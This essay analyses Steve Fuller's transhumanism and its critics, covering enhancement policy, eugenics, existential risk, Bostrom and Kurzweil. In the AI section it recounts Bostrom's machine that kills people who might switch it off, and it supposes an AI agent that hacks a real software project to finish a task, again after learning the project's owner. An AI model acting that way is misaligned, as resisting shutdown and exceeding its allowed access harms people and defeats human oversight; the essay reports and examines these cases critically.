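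In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview, Fuller still puts one principle first, proaction, and treats precaution as a side constraint. He has defended this attitude by drawing on an old debate about belief. W. K. Clifford held that people should never believe anything on insufficient evidence, while William James thought they may sometimes believe first and so help make the belief true. Fuller puts proactionaries on James's side. In *Fuller's Categorical Imperative*, a later SERRC piece, Holbrook (2013) adds Nietzsche and Kant to the proactionaries' intellectual ancestry.

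Holbrook and Briggle think the comparison misdescribes the precautionary camp. They call a danger *uncertain* when nobody can say how probable it is, and a *risk* once someone can. A precautionary regulator demands research that turns uncertainty into risk, and may then accept the risk. They are right, and Fuller has reason to agree. He says progress can be measured by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept greater risks, and people cannot knowingly accept a danger that nobody has studied.

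### Always already disabled

State support for enhancement would also change life for people who did not want it. Natalie Szczechowski, a student in the North Texas class, asked Fuller whether people would be more satisfied with life if they thought of themselves as "always already disabled", as he expects them to in future. The phrase means that whatever someone can do now falls short of what they could do with the next improvement. Fuller's answer, which Brown and colleagues published, amounts to no. He says that natural differences in speed, strength or intelligence become a social hierarchy, which then becomes a contest because everyone is led to think they can reach the top. He calls individual frustration and anxiety the "background noise of social progress", and he thinks philosophers who prize satisfaction have usually had low ambitions.

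He then concedes two serious problems. One is the problem of positional goods, which lose value to their owner as other people acquire them. Suppose a hundred candidates sit an examination for ten university places, and a pill adds ten marks to anyone's score. If only the candidate in fifteenth position takes it, she rises to fifth and wins a place. If all hundred take it, she is fifteenth again. Every candidate has then paid for the pill and risked its side effects, but the same ten people go to university as would have gone without it. A right to free pills would save the candidates money, but the state would be paying for pills that brought no benefit unless the students also learned more.

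The other problem is that people would have no reasonable way to opt out as the standard of "normal" rises. For example, a surgeon might make a serious error in 2% of her operations, the average for her hospital. Then a new implant halves the error rate, and most of her colleagues get it. Patients benefit, so this good is not merely positional. But the hospital's insurer now expects an error rate of 1%, and the surgeon, who is as skilled as before, has to accept brain surgery or find another job, even though no law requires the implant. Fuller expects little sympathy for people like her. He imagines someone late in this century asking a person why they had not taken the latest enhancement drug, and thinks "I wanted to remain normal" will not be an acceptable answer.

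Small concessions can add up to the same pressure. In *Transhumanism in the Context of Social Epistemology*, Markova (2017) observes that even people who oppose such changes accept them to get medical help or make daily life easier, and that much of the change happens without their noticing.

Fuller concludes that both problems are "definitive of the human condition", since people are dissatisfied by nature. That may be true of humanity in general, but it doesn't help a government decide what to fund. Some enhancements are like the pill, and others are like vaccination, where each person benefits more when others have it too. A welfare state has good reason to fund the second kind first. The surgeon's case is a reason to give the right to refuse some protection. Fuller told another student, Mike Watson, that autonomy is a "bottom-line condition for humanity" and that people themselves "need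 to say yes", which would support such protection because a yes means little when refusing means losing a career.

### Test scores and the eugenics defence

Lauren Griffith, another member of the class, asked how anyone would measure who was ahead. She wanted to know which tests Fuller's claims about "categorical inferiority" were based on, and why he trusted them. She argued that scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, correlate with the income of the area where a pupil lives, so a society that rewards high scores makes poverty hereditary and preserves the effects of racial segregation. She also asked what he thought of "difference without domination".

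Fuller agreed that no existing measure captures the full range of human intelligence, but he rejected what he took to be the question's implication, that people should stop trying to improve such measures. He then defended the original purpose of eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity, while acknowledging "all the horrible things" done in its name. He said its whole point was to break inherited patterns of advantage, and that eugenicists wanted to find out whether the rich were relying on unearned wealth and whether talented poor people were failing for lack of capital. He added that "equality of opportunity" began as a eugenics slogan, and that until the rise of Nazism most eugenicists were middle-class socialists, the best known of them in Britain's Fabian Society.

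The historical record supports part of this. Prominent Fabians, including Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, favoured eugenics, and the movement had a following on the left. But the movement as a whole was not "largely" socialist. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, had argued in *Hereditary Genius* that ability runs in eminent families, and he wanted such families to have more children, which would reinforce an inherited pattern. In the United States, Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, a case about a poor young woman whom the state had institutionalised. These laws came before Nazi rule and fell heavily on people with little money or power. Fuller gives no source for the origin of the slogan.

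Even if his history were better, Fuller would not have answered Griffith. To find talented people who lack capital, a eugenicist of his kind needs a test whose results do not depend on capital, and Griffith's complaint was that SAT results do. If officials move resources toward high scorers before such a test exists, they will send more money to districts that already have more. Fuller can reasonably call for research into a better measure, but the policy has to wait until there is one.

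Fuller has also pursued eugenics seriously. One chapter of *The proactionary imperative* (Fuller and Lipińska, 2014) is subtitled "recovering the science of eugenics". Later in the class dialogue, he told Watson that society would need to measure "baseline competence" in every generation, so that children do not simply inherit their parents' jobs, and he mentioned genetic differences ("aka race") as one possible basis for organising a supranational body. He doubted that any group would acquire the skills to dominate the rest of humanity for long, and worried more about a "soft totalitarianism" in which everyone dominates everyone.

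### Frodeman on limits, and other critics

Frodeman, who had taught the class with Brown, published "Anti-Fuller: Transhumanism and the Proactionary Imperative" on SERRC in 2015. His review of Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations*, "Blank and Pitiless", appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2020. He calls Fuller the leading philosopher of transhumanism and his account "at points brilliant", but he thinks Fuller looks down on suffering from a great height.

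His main example is the industrial revolution. A proactionary can say that it hurt many people but was worth it in hindsight. Frodeman replies that the workers who lost their lives to the mills would hardly have agreed to die for the comfort of later generations. This objection identifies the weak point in Fuller's scheme of compensation, because the dead can't be compensated and the people who judge the bargain worthwhile are those who inherited the gains. Frodeman adds that the stakes have grown since the atom bomb, because an accident with a sufficiently powerful technology might leave no one to learn from it. A gambler who takes only risks he can recover from would have to avoid such technologies.

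Frodeman also complains that the book doesn't discuss the price of enhancement, whether only the rich would get it, or what would stop enhanced people from dominating the "normals". It also leaves out how young people would find work if their elders kept their jobs into a second century. The welfare-state essay begins to deal with access, so the complaint fits the 2019 book better than Fuller's work as a whole, but the essay doesn't discuss jobs or domination.

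Frodeman's own decisive objection is that limits are part of what makes people human. Following Heidegger, he says that to be human is to care and to receive care, and that nobody can care for an immortal, who has no need of it. He thinks solidarity likewise grows out of shared vulnerability. Transhumanism would therefore, in his view, be a disaster even if it succeeded, because the resulting beings would not be recognisably human. The same theme runs through the book he had wanted to call *On Limit*. Frodeman (2020), in *Response to Mark Coeckelbergh's Review*, describes transhumanism as society's "de facto goal", the fulfilment of a modern dream of infinite power, and in the review he suggests slowing technology down.

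Frodeman's argument about care proves less than he wants. People who stopped ageing could still drown, lose a child or have their hearts broken, and they would need one another's help. Only invulnerability would make care pointless, and a doubled lifespan, which he also fears, would not make people invulnerable. His point about the generations is stronger, because elders who never leave do harm to those waiting behind them, however kind everyone is.

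Ben Ross, a doctoral student of Frodeman's, chose a less hostile image in "Between Poison and Remedy: Transhumanism as Pharmakon". SERRC published it in 2017 under *Comments*, its heading for responses to earlier contributions. *Pharmakon* is a Greek word that means both a medicine and a poison. The image suits the surgeon's implant, which saves patients but takes away her freedom to refuse. Ross later wrote a dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2019), and his committee included both Briggle and Fuller, the target of "Anti-Fuller".

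In 2018 Collier charged Remedios and Dusek's book about Fuller with technological determinism. The charge does not quite fit Fuller himself. In the class answers of 2014, he was asked about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that humans will soon merge with computers. Fuller replied that growth in computing power does not determine how fast a society absorbs it, and that the merger would take longer than Kurzweil thinks, but that "we're heading there nonetheless". He also insisted that people should have a vote on their future, even if it would be more efficient not to give them one. Strict determinism would make that vote pointless. Fuller seems to believe that technology sets the direction of change and society controls only its speed, which leaves voters little to decide.

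In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller compared people who accept a natural lifespan to zombies, whom transhumanists might kill, avoid or bring fully to life. In *Politics as Zombie Warfare*, the philosopher David Roden, posting as turingcop, objects that transhumanists who claim to extend humanist values must treat their opponents as people open to reason. He argues that Fuller's comparison treats them as closed to reason before any argument has begun.

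### Twelve girls and five statements

On 7 February 2022 Fuller spoke about transhumanism at Lady Margaret School, a girls' school in London, at the invitation of a former student. He had discussed the subject with teenagers before, and he cites Emilie Whitaker's 2014 SERRC article, "Beyond Black and Green: The New Dystopian Plains", as a source. The colours in her title recall a divide he had proposed in the 2013 e-mails with Briggle and colleagues, between Greens who want to return people to nature and "Black" proactionaries who would let the Earth degrade and look to the black skies of space.

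Twelve girls attended. As Fuller (2022), in *Transhumanism in the Schools Redux*, explains, he had sent them a survey shortly beforehand, with five statements that he described as true. For each one a girl could answer that she liked it, had mixed feelings or hated it. The statements concerned:

1. a US Supreme Court decision that a smartphone is part of its owner's person;
2. Harbisson's claim to be a cyborg with distinctive rights;
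3. gene therapies that might keep people at 30 or 40 forever;
4. digital avatars that outlive the dead;
5. the extension of "uplift" to animals, including devices for communicating with them.

The girls most liked the statement about animals and most disliked the one about ageing. The dislike surprised Fuller, because eternal youth is the centre of transhumanism's public appeal. In discussion, they raised the idea that life gets its meaning from being finite. Fuller also sensed that they worried about what would happen to the social order if nobody aged, when young people already struggle to get ahead. He thought this might prove to be the movement's "Achilles heel". The worry matches Frodeman's point about the generations, but here it comes from young people, who would have to wait longer for their turn.

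Twelve volunteers from one leading school cannot show what their generation thinks. Fuller's article ranks the statements without giving the counts. If, for example, nine of the twelve girls had disliked a statement, and they had been a random sample of London schoolgirls, the true share could still be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. The wording of the favourite, Statement 5, also makes its popularity hard to interpret. Its question about why animals should not have the same privilege as humans invites agreement, and it then mentions devices for deeper relationships with them. A girl who would love to talk to her dog could like the statement without wanting to enhance the dog. Twelve girls are enough, however, to show that well-informed teenagers can reject the movement's main selling point for reasons its adult supporters seldom discuss.

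After the session Fuller spoke for almost another hour with a pupil considering a career in law. They discussed whether cyborgs are human and whether rising standards of "normal" would create worse inequality, and he encouraged her plan because he expects the courts to decide most of these questions. But his first statement would have misled her about what they have decided so far, because he told the girls that the Supreme Court had judged taking someone's smartphone comparable to "a serious blow to the brain". The nearest ruling is *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone. Chief Justice John Roberts joked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy", but the case was about privacy, and the Court accepted that officers could seize a phone and hold it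 while they applied for the warrant.

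## Artificial intelligence, the singularity and existential risk

The risks in Fuller's welfare-state essay leave survivors, who can learn from what went wrong, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom discussed a danger that might leave none. He argued that an artificial intelligence able to improve its own design could overtake people at nearly every intellectual task, and might then pursue whatever goal it had without regard for them. In his best-known example, the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might kill people without being hostile to them, because their bodies contain material it could use and because they might try to switch it off.

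Fuller answered the same year in "Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks—or Transhumanism", a three-page SERRC essay that the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also put on its website. He finds Bostrom's view "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it treats risk as a threat and ignores what radical change might make possible. His own case has three premises:

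1. A catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much likelier than one that kills everybody.
2. The best guide to such a catastrophe is Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.
3. Severe disruption lets people pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block.

### Partial catastrophe and extinction

The first premise is probably true, but Bostrom can accept it. In his opening paragraph, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Fuller reports that Bostrom's case depends on the size of the loss, even if its probability is small. Bostrom estimated that loss in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come.

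Suppose a catastrophe kills 4 billion people, half the present population, and civilisation then recovers. Extinction would mean the loss of about 2.5 million times as many lives, nearly all of them future ones. The catastrophe would have to be about 2.5 million times as likely as extinction for the expected loss to be the same.

Fuller cannot easily resist this arithmetic by denying that never being born harms anyone. The denial would help him, because if only living people count, extinction is just twice as bad as losing half of them, and his premise supports his conclusion. But in the North Texas answers that Brown and colleagues published, he says that future people may be the ones who gain from daring, and that our humanity lies largely in a capacity for "intergenerational self-identification". Someone who justifies present sacrifices by what later generations gain has to count it as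 a loss if there are no later generations.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A few million people living forever under a machine that decides everything for them would qualify, so Fuller's argument requires survivors to recover as well as survive. In a later essay for the IEET, he writes that people are too weak to build a weapon that could kill everyone and too capable to be permanently defeated by their own mistakes. He doesn't argue for either claim. The second is especially doubtful for superintelligence, because a machine that had taken control from humanity would still be running after the disaster and might prevent a recovery, whereas a nuclear war would end.

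The later essay also compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that the prospect of eternal damnation should outweigh any doubts about God. The comparison has some force, because Bostrom claimed in a 2013 paper that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and reasoning of that kind could justify almost any policy. But in 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and an estimate that high is reason enough to take the danger seriously without a wager.

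In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage complained that its ideas were often mischaracterised. Fuller clearly mischaracterises them in his essay when he asks where the cyborgs are in Bostrom's scenario and says Bostrom refuses to consider that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. The book's second chapter discusses both brain implants and "whole brain emulation", copying a brain's workings into software. Bostrom doubted that implants would produce superintelligence first, because brain surgery is dangerous and a device outside the skull can provide most of the same benefits.

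### What Kahn recommended

Kahn called his method "thinking the unthinkable". As Fuller describes it, the method involves imagining that a quarter or half of the world's population has died in a nuclear war, working out what the survivors would need, and developing it now. Fuller thinks this is politically easier than trying to prevent the war, for example through unilateral disarmament. The results are also useful if the war never comes. He credits the method with the internet and, in the 1960s, with providing reasons to promote racially mixed marriages, buildings that suit disabled people, and the ecology movement's wish to do more with less. Marriage and disability were relevant because radiation would cause mutations, and people expecting more biological variety would learn to tolerate it.

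Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) gives Fuller less support than he suggests. Its table of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes pairs 2 million dead with one year of economic recovery and 160 million dead with a century. Kahn believed that survivors could rebuild and that planning would help them, but he counted genetic damage among the harms of war, and much of the book is about how to deter war. He wanted a large civil defence programme, which the United States never built on the scale he proposed, so Fuller's later statement that "we did largely follow Kahn's advice" is doubtful.

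The examples are also weak. The Defense Department funded ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, mainly so that researchers could share scarce computers, although Paul Baran, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, had designed a communications network to survive a nuclear attack. Fuller offers no evidence that fear of mutations helped end bans on interracial marriage or make buildings accessible. The Supreme Court struck down the marriage bans in 1967 in response to a constitutional challenge to Virginia's law by a married couple, the Lovings. Disabled people campaigned for accessible buildings.

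Even if Fuller is right about all of these benefits, they came in a world where the bombs never fell. They are evidence that preparing for disaster can be useful, but not that disaster itself is an opportunity. Fuller comes close to admitting this when he writes that "we win even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens". If so, preventing Doomsday deserves at least as much effort as preparing for the day after.

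Fuller's later essay claims that the survivors of a global catastrophe might do better than their predecessors, borrowing an idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Countries that industrialised late often did so quickly, because they could learn from those ahead of them and skip some steps. Fuller expects the survivors to have the same advantage. But Gerschenkron's latecomers could also buy machines and borrow money from richer neighbours. The survivors would have records to learn from, but perhaps no functioning economy to trade with.

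In the same essay, Fuller takes a better idea from the archaeology of hunting weapons. A reliable tool is strong enough for every stress its maker foresees, while a maintainable one is easy to repair when something unforeseen breaks it. In 2014 he had praised Cold War planning as "overdesign", which is the way to make a reliable tool. He now prefers maintainable societies, because nobody can foresee every disaster. For instance, a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations could keep staff who know how to schedule them by hand. Fuller also wants social scientists to show disaster scenarios to experts and the public, ask which losses would matter most to human life, and use the answers to guide research. None of these proposals requires welcoming the disaster, and Bostrom could support them all.

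### The price of an opportunity

Britain's postwar reforms are better evidence for Fuller's third premise than Kahn is. British governments founded the National Health Service and much of the modern welfare state just after the Second World War, and wartime experience had made voters more willing to support both. War can make political reform easier, but this war also killed tens of millions of people, most of whom lived outside Britain.

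By Fuller's figures, Kahn's scenario would kill 2 to 4 billion people today. He told Mike Watson, one of the Texas students, that climate disasters might kill large numbers of people sooner than any singularity, and would fall disproportionately on the world's poor. So the people a disaster is most likely to harm are also the least able to use any opportunity it creates. The 2014 essay ends by granting that people who do not survive such a transition, or whose values date from before it, need not share the survivors' good opinion of it. The concession is honest, but Fuller does not adjust his argument to account for it.

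He returned to the subject in *Apocalypse Now?* (2022), an end-of-year essay for SERRC that grew out of his Warwick course on "The Sociology of End Times". The essay doesn't discuss AI. It defines violence as an interruption that sends a normal development down a path it would not otherwise have taken. Violence in this sense can be slow, and its victims may not notice it. Fuller says "structural violence", the usual term for harm done by social arrangements, is easily understood as a hostile description of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, the replacement of old industries by new ones. Fuller had used Schumpeter's phrase in 2014 to praise Kahn.

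Fuller also notes that slow violence makes it hard to blame anyone. After many years the victims or their descendants have adjusted, and statutes of limitations block most claims for historic damage. This is a serious problem for his own politics, because he had promised compensation to people harmed by risks that others take. If the harm takes a generation to appear, his scheme would seldom pay. Elsewhere in the essay, in discussing how to plan revolutions, he writes that the most efficient way to learn from mistakes is to let other people make them. He closes by describing a fever in which some patients die and others carry on stronger than ever.

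Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, raise the same question of costs about AI companies, which now warn of existential risk from their own products. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Frodeman also approached the subject through politics in *The Politics of AI* (2018), a two-page SERRC piece that takes a New York Times columnist as its starting point.

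### Learning to want what is coming

Near the end of the 2014 essay, Fuller says that humanity's "primary existential risk" is adaptive preference formation rather than annihilation, meaning that people come to want the world they think most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. He draws this from Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a history of the fear that machines have escaped human control. Earlier writers in that tradition worried more that people would become like machines than that machines would rule them.

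This is the most interesting idea in the essay, and it fits Bostrom's definition better than Fuller notices. If people settled permanently and contentedly for a diminished life, humanity would have lost its potential without anyone dying. The idea also matches a fear Fuller expressed to Watson, that a future dystopia would resemble Huxley's *Brave New World* more than Orwell's *1984* because people would too easily adopt their masters' view of the world and consider themselves part of the team.

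But Fuller then makes adaptation the measure of success. He writes that people come through an existential risk largely if they or the next generation have changed their values enough to see the result as good. The citizens of *Brave New World* pass that test, since nearly all of them like their world. In the welfare-state essay, he likewise treats the fact that a generation learned to love cars as a point in favour of innovation. Fuller needs a way to distinguish people who have discovered that a change is good from people who have merely got used to it. He might ask whether they could still reverse the change if they wanted to. That test would favour slower and more cautious innovation than he usually recommends.

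### Kurzweil and the ignorant user

Fuller disagreed with Kurzweil about speed. Kurzweil reasons from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Innovations also get cheaper as they spread, which helps them spread further, but Fuller told the class that society's uptake need not follow the same law. He thought the delay would give people time to adjust, with help from what he called a "propaganda stream" of news stories, science-fiction films and video games.

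Watson asked whether the singularity might lead to mass extermination or to machines enslaving everyone. Fuller answered that a nearer threat was a system that works against its own users without adequate warning, because of human ignorance and not malice by the computers. He gave the example of the 2008 financial crisis, saying that most of the transactions that triggered it were between machines whose algorithms their owners did not understand.

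That is a poor description of 2008, because machines trading with one another did not cause the collapse. People sold mortgages to borrowers who could not repay them, and bankers packaged the loans into securities that rating agencies graded far too highly. Many of them trusted mathematical models they understood badly, so Fuller has a point about ignorance. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 would have been a better example. An automated program sold a very large number of stock-index contracts, other programs reacted, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

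Fuller told Watson that "decentralised autonomous corporations", businesses run by software with little human involvement, were here to stay and threatened ordinary firms more than states. Firms exist partly because finding and bargaining with a new partner for every transaction is expensive, and software reduces that cost. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that was the best-known early attempt at such a business. Within weeks, someone exploited an error in its code to withdraw about a third of the money, which the fund's owners had not understood the code allowed.

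Fuller was right to separate computing power from its uptake, but the gap between them may not give society much time to adjust. Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029, and a laboratory could build such a machine by then even if most of society took decades to adopt it. AI can also speed up AI research once a few laboratories use it, so its powers could grow very quickly while everyone else is still getting used to the previous version. Fuller's propaganda stream has not persuaded everyone, either. *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of the British public said they were afraid of AI.

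Fuller's choice between malice and ignorance also looks too narrow. Shah mentions recent cases of AI agents hacking into companies. Suppose that during a test such an agent attacks a real software project because this helps it finish its task. The testers' ignorance might explain why the project was exposed. But if they then told the agent that the project belonged to an unrelated person, and it attacked again, their ignorance would not explain the second attack, and the agent could have acted without malice. Bostrom's machine, which harms people because they are in the way of its goal, would be a closer comparison, although an attack on one software project does far less harm than the end of humanity.

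### A merging of minds

Watson also asked whether supercomputers would replace the elites, and whether Kurzweil was insane to expect to become a "techno-god". Fuller replied that one should understand the singularity as "a kind of merging of minds", in which no single mind dominates the rest. He said he took seriously the physicist Frank Tipler, a Christian who defends a singularity on both scientific and theological grounds. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that intelligent life would spread through a universe that eventually collapses, and would gain enough computing power at the end to bring back the dead. Four years later, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely.

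The merger of people and computers that Fuller describes is consistent with his hope that people will become more God-like, but he gives no reason to expect it. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity in a 1993 essay, listed four ways it might happen. Close links between people and computers were one, but another was a computer that became more intelligent than people without any merger. A merger also does not rule out domination, just as a large company's managers usually run the combined company after it merges with a small one.

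### Living in someone else's simulation

The class answers also contain Fuller's view of Bostrom's simulation argument, from a 2003 paper. Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a civilisation with enormously greater technology than ours, and supposes that it could run detailed simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people in them. He argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
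2. Almost no posthuman civilisations choose to run many such simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument compares numbers of people. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *i* the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people is

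*pin* / (*pin* + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each runs a million. Then *pin* is 100, and about 99% of people are simulated. If only one posthuman civilisation in a billion runs simulations, the share falls to about 0.001%.

Carl Jacob had asked about the first statement. Fuller thought it very unlikely, and said that the Cold War had given humanity many opportunities to test it. He accepted the third statement because he regards the argument as a high-tech version of the argument from design, which infers God's existence from the order of the world.

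Fuller's Cold War evidence is weak. Humanity survived one period of danger, but it has not become posthuman, and any civilisation able to discuss its chances must have survived so far. A bigger problem is that he does not mention the second statement. Rejecting the first still leaves the second and third, and posthumans might have many reasons not to run ancestor simulations. They might find them dull, or think it cruel to create people who suffer as we do. Bostrom himself thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly equally among the three statements.

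Even if we do live in a simulation, that does not give Fuller the God he wants. The simulation's builder might be a finite being who is not especially wise or good. The idea also fits badly with Fuller's reply to *Superintelligence*. In 2002 Bostrom listed the shutdown of a simulation we live in as an existential risk, and planning for the day after would not help with that. Bostrom's simulation argument also assumes that a computer can have a conscious mind. A few months after accepting the argument's conclusion, Fuller accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that possibility.

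### Digital clones and unread papers

Fuller's later pieces on digital minds are more modest. "Digital Clones as the Epitome of Life as a Work of Art", which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published in 2022, is a museum text for the exhibition "You and Robot—What Is Human?" He returned to the idea of life as a work of art that May. In *Getting the Measure of Humanity*, an essay for the Aachen research centre, Fuller (2022) asks whether a more open idea of who is human can last in a world of finite resources. He finds Kant's hope that the circle of humanity would keep expanding attractive, but leaves open whether it is feasible. Digital people would make that question pressing, because software is easy to copy and a million clones of one person would need electricity that other people, digital or otherwise, might want.

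In *Doing Justice To Machines In An "Organicist" World*, Fuller (2015) also argues that comparisons between people and thinking machines are "invariably biased in our favour". Roads, buildings and user-friendly goods help people to display their intelligence, but people forget how much help they are getting because they designed these things for themselves.

Ten years later, in Futures Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, recorded at Warwick in November 2025, Fuller stressed that generative AI feeds on "our own stuff" and is not a foreign entity eating our minds. He said its results surprise people partly because they have never properly read what they wrote. According to Fuller, about 80% of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread, since researchers crowd into fashionable topics to get jobs and funding. These pressures don't apply to AI, so he thinks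 it could search everything academics have produced and find answers that nobody has explored.

The idea has a good precedent in the work of Don Swanson, the information scientist who introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" that Fuller uses. In 1986 Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described fish oil's effects on the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and that hardly anyone had connected the two. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. Fuller's 80% is much too high for medicine, where most papers receive at least one citation within a few years, but even a small neglected share could contain many such connections.

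Fuller is too confident, though, that AI processes this literature without academics' biases. A language model is trained on what people have written, and they write far more about famous papers than about neglected ones. It may therefore repeat the popular answer unless someone directs it to the neglected papers. Swanson found his connection by deliberately reading two sets of papers that rarely cited each other, and a researcher could instruct an AI system to do the same.
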